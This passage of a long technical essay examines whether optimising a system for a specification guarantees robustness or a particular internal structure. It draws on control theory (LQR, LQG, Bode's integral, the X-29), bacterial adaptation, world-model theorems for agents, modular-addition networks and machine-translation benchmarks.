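which is still greater than 1. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, credit Kalman with the general form of this inequality, which he published in 1964. Safonov and Athans extended the margins to plants with several inputs in 1977. According to *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR*, a page of course notes, they hold for any linear plant and any quadratic cost that meet the standard conditions for the regulator.

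Someone who knows only that a sealed controller is optimal for some cost function of this kind can therefore conclude that it will keep working if the actuator drops to 60% of its strength. This holds whether an engineer solved the equations or a neural network learned the same behaviour by trial and error. The example is among the strongest available for Drexler's argument.

The margin also holds under slightly imperfect optimisation, at least for controllers that push in proportion to x. Those within 1% of the lowest cost have k between about 2.68 and 3.38, and even the weakest is stable for any m above 0.37. But an opaque controller need not be proportional. It might score almost perfectly from the starting points its developers tested and behave quite differently from other starting points.

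Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, add the condition that the cost must have no term that multiplies the state by the input. The cost (u + 1.1x)² has such a term. The controller u = −1.1x is optimal for it because it keeps the total at zero, the lowest possible value, but this controller fails if the actuator loses 10% of its strength. Every stabilising proportional controller is optimal for some cost of this form, so knowing only that a controller is optimal for some unspecified cost tells us nothing about its margins.

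### The guarantee disappears when the controller has to estimate

The regulator works from an exact measurement of every variable in the plant. Most real controllers have noisy sensors that measure only some of the variables. The standard remedy is a Kalman filter, a program that combines the measurements with the model to estimate the rest. For a linear plant with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, a Kalman filter feeding a regulator has the lowest average cost of any controller. Engineers call the combination linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, or LQG.

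Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins this combination guarantees. His abstract reads, in full, "There are none." He proved it with a plant that has two variables:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

The sensor measures only x₁, with noise of intensity 1. The random disturbance w has intensity σ² and affects both variables equally. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

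*no gain margins lqg* (2017), a blog post, works through the example. The optimal controller pushes against the sum of the two estimates with strength f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects its estimates with strength d = 2 + √(4 + σ²) whenever the measurement differs from its prediction. Suppose again that the real plant responds m times as strongly as the model predicts, while the filter goes on using m = 1. The loop can be stable only if both of these quantities are positive:

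1 + (1 − m)df

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df

The upper expression requires m to be less than 1 + 1/(df). If q and σ² are both 60, then d and f are both 10, and the loop fails if the plant responds just over 1% more strongly than expected. If d and f are both 10,000, it fails at m = 1.000001. The designer cannot fix this by choosing gentler weights, because d and f are always greater than 4, so the upper limit on m is always below 1.0625. If the controller could measure both variables exactly, the loop with f = 10,000 would be stable for every m from 0.0004 upwards.

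The assumption of exact state measurement failed. The filter estimates the state, using a copy of the model to predict what each push will do. When a push has a different effect, the estimates go wrong, and the controller responds strongly to them. The specification included random noise in the plant and the sensor but treated the model as exact, so the controller is optimal only for that model.

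In Doyle's example, the margins shrink as the designer puts less weight on control effort or assumes larger disturbances. Many engineers at the time made those changes hoping to make a design less sensitive. Doyle suggests relaxing the filter's optimality instead, by designing it as if the plant had extra, fictitious noise. The filter then relies less on the model and more on the sensor.

Many LQG controllers have good margins, but the counterexample shows that optimality does not guarantee them, so engineers have to check each design. Learned controllers usually need the same check, because they rarely have exact measurements of everything that matters.

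### A limit on every controller

There is also a limit that applies to good and bad controllers alike. The sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L) gives the factor by which feedback shrinks or amplifies disturbances at each frequency. Values of |S| below 1 mean that feedback is helping. A large |S| means that L is close to −1, so the loop is fragile. In real loops, L falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. The engineer Hendrik Bode showed that, in that case, the integral of ln|S| over all frequencies is zero if L has no unstable poles. In the 1980s Freudenberg and Looze extended the result to loops that do have them, and engineers call the general formula Bode's integral too:

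∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π(p₁ + p₂ + …)

where the p's are the real parts of the loop's unstable poles. Reducing sensitivity at some frequencies therefore increases it at others, and an unstable plant makes the total worse.

*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the published version of a 1989 lecture, compares ln|S| to dirt and the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move the dirt but never get rid of any. In this analogy, more advanced design software is a bigger digging machine with the same amount of dirt to move.

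In the single-variable example, the regulator keeps |S| below 1 at every frequency and the integral is −π/2. This apparent violation of the law is possible only because L falls off no faster than 1/ω, which requires an actuator that responds instantly. Adding a single lag to the loop, however short, raises the integral to π, as long as the loop remains stable. |S| must then exceed 1 at some frequencies, where Kalman's inequality no longer holds. If the lag is very short, the excess is spread thinly over high frequencies and does little harm, but slower hardware does more. With two lags of 0.1 time units each, one in the actuator and one in the sensor, the regulator fails if the plant responds more than 5.4 times as strongly as expected, whereas without the lags there is no upper limit.

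Stein warns designers not to count on spreading the excess thinly, because this requires the loop to behave very precisely over a wide range of frequencies. Physical hardware behaves predictably only up to some frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth, and the excess has to fit below it. With an unstable pole at p and an available bandwidth of Ω, the peak of |S| is at least about e^(πp/Ω).

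His everyday example is balancing a stick on a hand. The stick's unstable pole is √(g/ℓ), where g is gravitational acceleration and ℓ is the stick's length, so shorter sticks fall faster. People can react usefully up to about 2 cycles per second, or 12.6 radians per second. The peak sensitivity is then at least 2.2 for a one-metre stick and about 12 for a ten-centimetre one. At a sensitivity of 12, an error of less than a tenth in the loop is enough to cause instability, however much the person practises.

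We can therefore put a lower bound on the fragility of any controller for a plant if we know only how unstable the plant is and how fast its hardware can respond. The integral is a result about linear systems, but it also applies to a smooth neural-network controller when disturbances around a steady state are small.

### An aircraft that was almost too unstable to fly

Stein applied this reasoning to the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, whose control system he knew from his work at Honeywell. The aircraft's designers deliberately made it unstable to improve its aerodynamics at high speed. In some conditions the unstable pole was as large as 6 radians per second, so a pitch error doubled about every 0.12 seconds, and flying the aircraft by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick.

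Stein put the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second and assumed that the aircraft needed good performance up to 3. The integral then gives a peak sensitivity of at least

e^((6π + 3)/40) ≈ 1.7

His realistic version of the loop had a phase margin of at most 35 degrees, but the military specification required 45. Several teams had used advanced optimisation software on the problem, and none found an acceptable controller. The X-29 flew because the authorities relaxed the specification.

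Grauer, an engineer at NASA, rechecked this analysis using detailed models of the aircraft. In one model he computed the integral for three versions of the loop with different filters and compensation. The result was 9.5872 each time, which is π times the unstable pole of 3.05, as the formula requires. In the least stable condition he examined, the normal control system had a phase margin of 35.0 degrees.

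But Grauer found that the effective bandwidth of 40 came from the actuators and the control law together, not mainly from the bending of the airframe and the sampling rate of the computers, as Stein had thought. The part of the control law that compensates for lag had raised the bandwidth from about 25 to 40. So although the total amount of "dirt" is the same for every controller, the room available for it depends partly on the controller, which makes the bound less firm than Stein implied. When Grauer applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, estimates based on the hardware alone were too optimistic. He concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for setting design limits.

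Limited actuator force also restricts how well a controller can stabilise an unstable plant. In the single-variable example, suppose the actuator cannot push harder than 1. Once x exceeds 1, x′ = x + u stays positive whatever the controller does, so x keeps growing. The regulator's guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes unlimited force. Stein connects the problem with the 1989 crash of a prototype Swedish fighter, the JAS-39 Gripen. Media reports at the time blamed how its control laws behaved when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, although the official investigation had not finished when he gave his lecture.

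### Forests optimised for the expected sparks

Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson later studied a more general version of the problem. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they argue that optimising a system for high performance under expected disturbances tends to make it very sensitive to unexpected ones. Their main example is a forest on a 32 by 32 grid, where each square is either empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on a random square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average fraction of squares that still hold a tree afterwards.

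If a forester plants trees at random, the yield starts to fall once about 59% of the squares are full, because most of the trees then form one connected mass. Carlson and Doyle instead made sparks much more likely in one corner than elsewhere and had an algorithm add trees one at a time, always in the square that gave the highest expected yield. The algorithm produced compact patches of trees separated by firebreaks, with yields above 0.9.

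These forests depend heavily on their firebreaks, and one misplaced tree can let a fire through. They also depend on sparks following the distribution used to optimise them, whereas in a random forest it makes no difference on average where the sparks fall. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the model and found that the best patch size in two dimensions is proportional to the spark probability raised to the power −2/3. If sparks are a thousand times rarer in one region than in another, its patches should be a hundred times larger. That is the best use of a limited supply of firebreaks. But if the climate changes and sparks become common in the region where they were rare, each one burns a hundred times as much forest as a spark in the other region.

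Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Complexity and robustness*, go further and call this combination of robustness and fragility one of the most important features of complex systems, not an accident of how they evolved. A toy forest model is weak support for such a broad claim, and the model has its own problems. Newman and colleagues note that it predicts far fewer large fires, relative to small ones, than real forests have. A later paper on the model, *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes*, describes what it calls an intrinsic flaw. As the grid grows, the best yield approaches 100% and the fires shrink to almost nothing, wherever the sparks fall. However, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, provide some support from elsewhere, with evidence that networks with linear dynamics cannot have both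 the best possible robustness and the best possible performance.

Robustness can still require only a small loss in average yield. Newman and colleagues changed the forester's objective so that large losses counted for much more than small ones. In one version, losing 90% of the forest counted about 140 times as heavily as losing half of it. On a 128 by 128 grid, this ruled out fires that destroy the whole forest and lowered the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.900. Forests with almost the same average yield can therefore have very different worst fires, and optimising for yield alone does little to favour the safer ones. The researchers also expected their forests to cope better with gaps in the firebreaks and changes in the sparks, but they did not test this.

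### Putting the uncertainty into the specification

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that deals with errors in the model. Seiler (2019), in *Robust Control*, names the modelling of uncertainty as one of its three pillars, alongside optimal control and fundamental limits such as Bode's integral. The engineer specifies a range of plants, any of which could be the real one, and looks for a controller that works on all of them rather than optimising for a single model. A common approach is to minimise the worst-case cost across the range. Thompson did something similar when he scored his later circuits on several chips.

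The single-variable example shows what this involves. Suppose the actuator might deliver as little as a quarter of the expected force. The original optimum, k = 3, then fails, since a quarter of 3 is less than the 1 needed for stability. The cost for a plant that responds m times as strongly is

(3 + k²) / (2(mk − 1))

which is highest at the smallest m. Minimising it at m = 0.25 gives k ≈ 8.36. This controller is stable over the whole range, but if the actuator turns out to work as expected, the cost is 4.95 instead of 3. The engineer has paid 65% more in normal operation for protection against a weak actuator.

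The protection covers only the variations the engineer listed. Suppose the real system also has the two lags of 0.1 time units that the engineer left out. The original controller would fail only if the actuator had more than 5.4 times its expected strength, but the "robust" one would fail at about 1.9 times. Guarding against a weak actuator has reduced the controller's tolerance of a strong one. If the engineer had listed the lags and allowed for an actuator of twice the expected strength, the same worst-case calculation would have rejected k = 8.36.

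## When does good performance require a particular internal structure?

Some specifications restrict the mechanism more than the one for Simon's counting device does. If a controller must exactly cancel every disturbance of a certain kind, even when the plant changes slightly, engineers can prove, without inspecting the controller's internals, that it contains a particular mechanism.

### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

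Suppose a heater has to keep a room at a set temperature while a window is open. Let y be the room's distance from the set temperature, d the distance that the draught alone would cause, and u the heater's correction, so that

y = d + u

A proportional controller sets u = −Ky, where K is its gain. Solving for y gives

y = d / (1 + K)

A gain of 99 leaves 1% of the disturbance, and a gain of 999 leaves 0.1%. No finite gain removes it entirely, because this controller acts only while there is an error. A very high gain also risks instability in a loop with lags.

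An integrator can remove the error completely. It keeps a running total z of the error, so that z′ = y, and the controller pushes in proportion to that total, with u = −kz. While any error remains, z and u keep changing, so the system can settle only when y is zero. At that point z stays at d/k, and the push exactly cancels d. In this example the error shrinks as e^(−kt). If the heater had half its expected strength, the error would take twice as long to shrink but would still go to zero.

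Suppose a controller's only input is the error, and it must bring that error to zero whatever the draught. Once the error is zero, its input is the same for every draught, but its output has to differ from one draught to another. It must therefore have an internal quantity that keeps its value while the error is zero and changes when it is not. A controller that measured the draught d directly and set its output u = −d would not need this quantity, but its correction would not stay exact when the plant changed. For example, a heater that was 10% too weak would leave a tenth of the disturbance uncorrected.

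Engineers call the general result the internal model principle. Francis and Wonham proved the best-known version, for linear systems, in the mid-1970s. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* explains that, roughly, a system that adapts to a class of disturbances must contain a subsystem that can generate all of them itself. For constant disturbances, this subsystem is an integrator, whose output stays constant when its input is zero. For a steady hum at 50 cycles per second, it is an oscillator at that frequency. The same paper notes that some extra condition is necessary, because a system whose output is always zero would adapt perfectly without containing a model. Francis and Wonham required the adaptation to survive small changes to the system.

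Later work shows where the principle is less secure. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for controllers with several inputs and outputs, but adds that it may be too strong when the controller only has to reject disturbances and not follow a target. Hepburn and Wonham extended the principle to nonlinear systems, but *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) finds one of their assumptions rather difficult to motivate.

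The principle also applies only when the specification requires exactly zero error. If the specification accepts an error of 1%, the controller with a gain of 99 satisfies it without an integrator. This matters when applying the principle to a sealed neural network, because no measurement can show that an error is exactly zero. If the error stays very small as the plant changes, that is good evidence that something in the network behaves like an integrator for the duration of the test. It might be a single neuron or a pattern spread over thousands.

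### How bacteria return to baseline

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a straight line, tumbles, and sets off in a new direction. When it senses more of an attractant, such as a nutrient, its receptors become less active and it tumbles less often, so it travels further when heading toward the attractant. If the concentration then stays constant, the receptors return to their earlier level of activity, which lets the cell respond to the next change. Biologists call this return perfect adaptation, and they wanted to know whether it required finely tuned amounts of each protein.

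Barkai and Leibler predicted in 1997 that it did not. Two enzymes do most of the work in the feedback loop. CheR attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active, and CheB removes the tags. Suppose that CheR works at a constant rate R, while CheB removes tags at a rate proportional to the receptors' activity A. The average number of tags per receptor, m, then follows

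m′ = R − BA

where B measures the strength of CheB. This can settle only when A = R/B, a value that does not depend on the amount of attractant. The tags are the integrator, because m adds up the difference between the receptors' activity and its resting value.

Cells that adapt exactly can still differ in resting activity and recovery time, as some invented numbers show. Let R be 1 tag per minute and B be 3, so the resting activity is one third. A large dose of attractant shuts the receptors down almost completely, and they need two extra tags to recover. CheR supplies these in roughly two minutes, and activity returns to exactly one third. A cell with twice as much CheR also adapts exactly, but its resting activity is two thirds and it recovers in roughly one minute.

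In 1999, Alon and colleagues tested the prediction in living bacteria by changing the amounts of the chemotaxis proteins. The precision of adaptation hardly changed, but resting behaviour and adaptation time varied strongly. The bacteria were therefore robust only in the property that the feedback loop guarantees. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* reports the same pattern in a mathematical model, where more CheR shortens the adaptation time.

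In 2000 Yi and colleagues traced perfect adaptation to integral feedback, the arrangement in the heater example. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* describes how a cell can build an integrator from a molecule that is produced at a rate that depends on the output and breaks down at a constant rate. Production can instead be constant while breakdown depends on the output, as in the equation for m. Biologists could therefore have guessed from *E. coli*'s behaviour alone that it contains an integrator, but not that the integrator uses methyl groups.

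They could not have guessed the wiring either. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* mentions that systems can also adapt through an incoherent feed-forward loop, in which a signal raises an output directly and also raises a second molecule that suppresses it. Suppose the signal has strength L, the suppressor follows x′ = L − x, and the output is y = L/x. For any constant L, x settles at L and the output returns to 1. Nothing in the wiring carries information from y back to x. But dividing the first equation by x gives

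(ln x)′ = y − 1

so the logarithm of x is a running total of the output's distance from 1. This system has an integrator too, in a form that is easy to miss.

Real cells may not meet the exact specification. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a living cell. If so, natural selection does not force cells to have an integrator, although it may still favour one. *E. coli* is also an unusually simple case. *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* (Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) points out that most bacteria have several versions of *E. coli*'s chemotaxis proteins and more complex pathways.

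### World models in general agents

In 1970 Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which attempts to show that anything able to control a system well is in some sense a model of it. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. By that standard, even a regulator that did the same thing in every state would count as a "model".

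Richens and his colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have a world model. An agent here is a system that chooses actions given a goal and the history so far, and a world model is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another.

The assumptions are that the world has a finite number of states and that the agent has at least two actions. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The chance of each outcome depends only on the current state and action, and never changes. The agent does not choose its actions at random.

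A goal is a sequence of steps or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a sequence might be to reach the kitchen eventually and then be in the hall at the next moment. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent is competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving every goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for that goal.

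Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. The theorem says that the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of this probability with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate is within 0.075 of the true value at a depth of 101, and within 0.024 at a depth of 1,001. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the permitted error at depth 101 is 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so the agent may encode almost no information about how often the event happens.

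The proof works by asking the agent to choose between two goals. Suppose a door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it. An experimenter asks the robot either to turn left first and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or to turn right first and then have it open more than k times. The robot's first move shows which goal it has chosen. If it always chooses the more likely goal, it turns right for every k up to 29 and left from 30 onwards. Dividing 30 by 100 gives the probability. The experimenter doesn't need access to the robot's internals or have to wait for it to push the door. A less reliable robot may switch at a slightly different k, which makes the estimate less accurate.

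The result does not apply to an agent that looks only one step ahead. Suppose its goal is to have the door open at the next moment, and it can push or pull. Pushing is the right choice whether the chances of success are 90% for pushing and 10% for pulling, or 2% and 1%, so the choice shows which action is more likely to work but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal one-step agent place no useful limit on any of the probabilities. With longer goals, the experimenter can estimate the probabilities by varying the threshold k and seeing where the agent's choice changes.

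An experiment tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents were trained on records of random behaviour, and those trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. The average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The result suggests that this assumption is stricter than necessary, although a world of 20 states is tiny.

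The word "contain" in the title has a weaker meaning than it may seem to. Richens and colleagues prove that someone could work out the probabilities from the agent's choices, but they acknowledge that this does not prove the agent uses a world model to plan. A vast table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions just as well as a network that simulates the world. The theorem also does not address whether the agent has a goal of its own.

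An accurate world model is enough to work out a good plan for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the environment. A specification broad enough to guarantee a world model therefore also guarantees that the system holds information useful for tasks its developers never set. This is awkward for Drexler, although one-step agents, which are closer to the bounded services he has in mind, can do their job perfectly without a world model.

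How much an agent has to know depends on the range of situations it has to handle. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. An agent that only has to pursue new goals in an unchanged environment can know less. For example, if two variables change at the same moment, it can plan with their joint probabilities without knowing which causes the other.

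### What later versions of the theorem changed

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and cannot see the whole state. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin at every either-or choice would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet nothing could be learned from its choices. The guarantee is also looser. For P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 201, the permitted error rises from about 0.053 to 0.079.

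He also shows that goals much simpler than counting successes in 100 pushes are enough. The experimenter can ask the robot to choose between having the door open r times in a row and having it stay shut s times in a row. If the door opens on 30% of pushes, a perfect robot prefers three failures in a row (a 34% chance) to one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures in a row (24%). These two choices alone show that the probability of opening is between about 0.276 and 0.318.

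The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states, there is no time limit, and an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach whatever state it needs. The agent therefore needs to know the relevant probability only for its first choice, and it can achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if speed mattered. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Most practical tasks meet at least one of these conditions.

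A stronger criticism concerns the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal up to a given depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that do not randomise and whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. It proves that if such an agent is imperfect, it cannot keep its failure rate under any fixed bound below 1 as goals get arbitrarily deep. Small shortfalls can compound. For example, an agent that loses 1% of its chance of success at each step keeps 37% of it after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000.

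One proposal is to check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. This suits tasks that depend on a few steps, such as logging in to a website, where an agent can succeed despite being badly wrong about the rest of the world. For the transitions that pass, the error bound is much tighter. With P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.01 and a depth of 100, the error is at most 0.008, compared with 0.071 under the original theorem. But the procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can confirm only that an agent's choices fit something the tester already knows.

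### Networks that add in different ways

Even if a system is correct on every possible input, that does not determine which method it uses. Researchers have studied this closely in small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add the numbers from 0 to 58 modulo 59. This task has only 3,481 possible inputs, so a lookup table could answer all of them.

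Earlier work had found that such networks place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. If the number a sits at angle wa, the network gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct sum. Computing this requires the network to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b.

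They found that other networks use a different method, which they call the Pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the pizza that the midpoint falls in. The score is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The additional factor is close to zero when the two numbers sit on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, three circles gave it 91.4% of the time, and the complete network was always right.

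The algorithm a network learned depended on design choices that did not affect its final accuracy. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, the mechanism that controls how this type of network combines its inputs. Strong attention led to Clocks and weak attention to Pizzas, and wider networks needed stronger attention to become Clocks. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Of the single-layer networks that reached full accuracy, only about 34% met a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles, and among deeper networks the share was 6% to 12%.

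Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed how different the two algorithms are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had released. They grouped the neurons that respond to the same circle and plotted each group's combined activity for every pair of numbers. In both networks the points formed a flat disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks followed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

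A network that received the two numbers separately, without first adding or mixing them, formed the surface of a doughnut instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that flattening the doughnut in the right direction produces the disc, and count the two as members of one family. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) identifies a still more abstract similarity between Clocks and Pizzas. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the network combines the groups to pick the correct one.

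Whether these networks share an algorithm depends partly on how much detail the description includes. The difference between a disc and a doughnut matters to someone who wants to edit a network, but not to someone who only wants to predict its answers. It is also unclear how uniform the networks are. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, which is hard to reconcile with the strict count by Zhong and colleagues unless imperfect circles qualify too.

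Any uniformity among the networks must come from their architecture and training, including the penalty on large parameters common in these experiments. The requirement to add correctly does not explain it, since the lookup table also meets that requirement. Thompson suspected that the breeding process had a similar influence on his circuit.

### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example with a picture of a skull. Its networks take the coordinates of a point and return its colour, so the full image shows a network's output for every input in its domain. Each internal neuron also has a value at every point, so its contribution can be drawn as an image too.

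One network produced an image of a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked, and nobody had set out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used standard training to make a second network reproduce the image. The outputs matched, but the internals were very different. The bred network came close to having each part handle one feature. The trained network had split single concepts into disconnected pieces, and pieces that should have been independent affected one another. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation and compare it to code full of copied fragments.

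When the researchers varied individual parameters, the bred network often changed the picture it produced in a meaningful way, and the trained one did so much less often. They suspect that large models have the same problem and that it makes them worse at learning and at handling unfamiliar material. This hypothesis is drawn from very small networks, and they do not blame the standard training method in general. But the example shows that two networks can produce the same output for every input and still differ in how easily someone could adapt them.

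*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) offers a way to describe this gap. Many internal arrangements can produce the same chosen set of outputs, but fewer also produce the same results when someone intervenes to change part of the process.

The integrator and the world model arise from specifications of this more demanding kind. The heater's controller has to cancel draughts of every size without measuring them, using a heater whose strength may change. The robot has to choose correctly as the experimenter moves the threshold from one goal to the next. In both cases the system must hold some quantity to get all the answers right, and an outsider can infer that it does. The skull specifies only the colour at each point, not what should happen if a parameter changes, so it gives no reason to prefer either network's internals.

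Even the more demanding specifications leave much of a system's internal structure open. The internal model principle requires a quantity that accumulates the error, but methyl groups or a software variable can serve equally well. The world-model theorem requires only that the agent's choices carry certain information. By that standard, every network that adds correctly contains the same addition table, whether it uses the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm or another one.

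### Do large models converge?

Large models face much broader demands than any of these small networks, and those demands might push them towards similar internals. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. A representation here is the pattern of activity with which a network encodes an input. Two networks have similar representations if, for example, both encode a cat more like a dog than like a bridge.

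*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) discusses reasons why this might happen. One is that adding tasks leaves fewer representations that can serve all of them. The same reasoning underlies counting the near-optimal set, with tasks as the constraints. Another is that standard training tends to favour simple representations, which would narrow the options further.

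Researchers disagree about what the measurements show. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the width and depth of networks inflate some of the usual similarity scores. After correcting for this, it finds that much of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappears, but the same inputs still tend to be close neighbours in different networks. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) disputes that the similarity is only local. It finds that vision and language models also share large-scale relationships between inputs, generally more so in larger models, but that the similarity is much weaker when the test requires the actual distances to match.

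Similar representations may also be weak evidence of how models reason. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and finds that the similarity is concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches an answer. The models were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, averaging 0.864 against 0.612 on a similarity scale where 1 means two networks arrange the inputs in the same geometric pattern.

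The paper concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared architecture and shared data, not from convergence on a common model of reality. This goes somewhat beyond its evidence, because the paper also reports that the models' first layers had almost no similarity, since they divide text into different units, and that the similarity emerged through what later layers had learned. Training therefore seems to create some common structure even as it makes the networks less alike overall. The paper compares this with mammal brains, which process the edges in an image in much the same way across species but differ greatly in how they plan and act on what they see.

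## Does optimising for one task remove abilities at other tasks?

Drexler predicted in 2019 that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, a claim specific enough to check. At the time, most developers of translation software were training networks on little besides translated text, and nobody expected such a network to drive. Drexler also thought that broad knowledge of the world could improve translation, so a translation system that knows what a motorway is would be consistent with his prediction. The system would contradict it only if it could still plan a vehicle's route after being optimised for efficiency.

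### General and specialised translators

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year on new texts. In 2025 it covered 60 systems, 36 from participating teams and 24 that the organisers added, most of them general language models. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, performed best. It beat the other models in 14 of the language pairs that human annotators judged.

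Specialised systems did well for their size. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, was the best entry in WMT's track for openly available models with no more than 20 billion. Another specialist, the 14-billion-parameter Algharb, came first for English to Chinese. But twenty-three submissions were existing language models, such as Qwen or Gemma, that teams had trained further, and only two listed systems were trained from scratch, both with fewer than a billion parameters.

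By late 2026 specialist models had come closer to the best general models. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of translation models from the Chinese company Tencent. The largest has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each piece of text, so it needs less computation to run. The team compared it with general models in two modes. In thinking mode, a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, which usually improves the answer but takes more computation. The table gives average scores out of 100 from two automatic judges on four sets of translation tests.

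| System | Type | Thinking mode | TransRubric score | GEMBA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3 (largest) | specialised | no | 88.50 | 81.87 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | general | no | 88.02 | 81.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | general | yes | 91.84 | 83.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | general | yes | 92.08 | 82.96 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | general | yes | 94.09 | 82.68 |

Hy-MT3 had the best average score of any system that answered without thinking, although Qwen3.8-Max used more than 30 times as much computation. The general models scored higher than Hy-MT3 when thinking was enabled.

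Tencent ran these tests itself, and the scores need some care. Tencent's TransRubric averages the verdicts of two language models. One of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also has the highest TransRubric score in the table. On GEMBA, which uses a different judge, it scores below both Claude and GPT. In a separate trial, TransRubric agreed with expert preferences between two translations only 60% of the time, which was still more often than seven of the ten professional annotators. This suggests that a half-point lead means very little.

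At WMT 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one, but human judges placed it considerably lower than the top systems, which is another reason for caution. It has also become hard to distinguish general systems from specialised ones. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks the 2026 entries automatically and puts GPT 5.5, Wayfinder and Lumen near the top. It describes all three as general-purpose, but the conference programme, in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, lists Wayfinder as an ensemble built for the translation task and Lumen as a specialised translation system.

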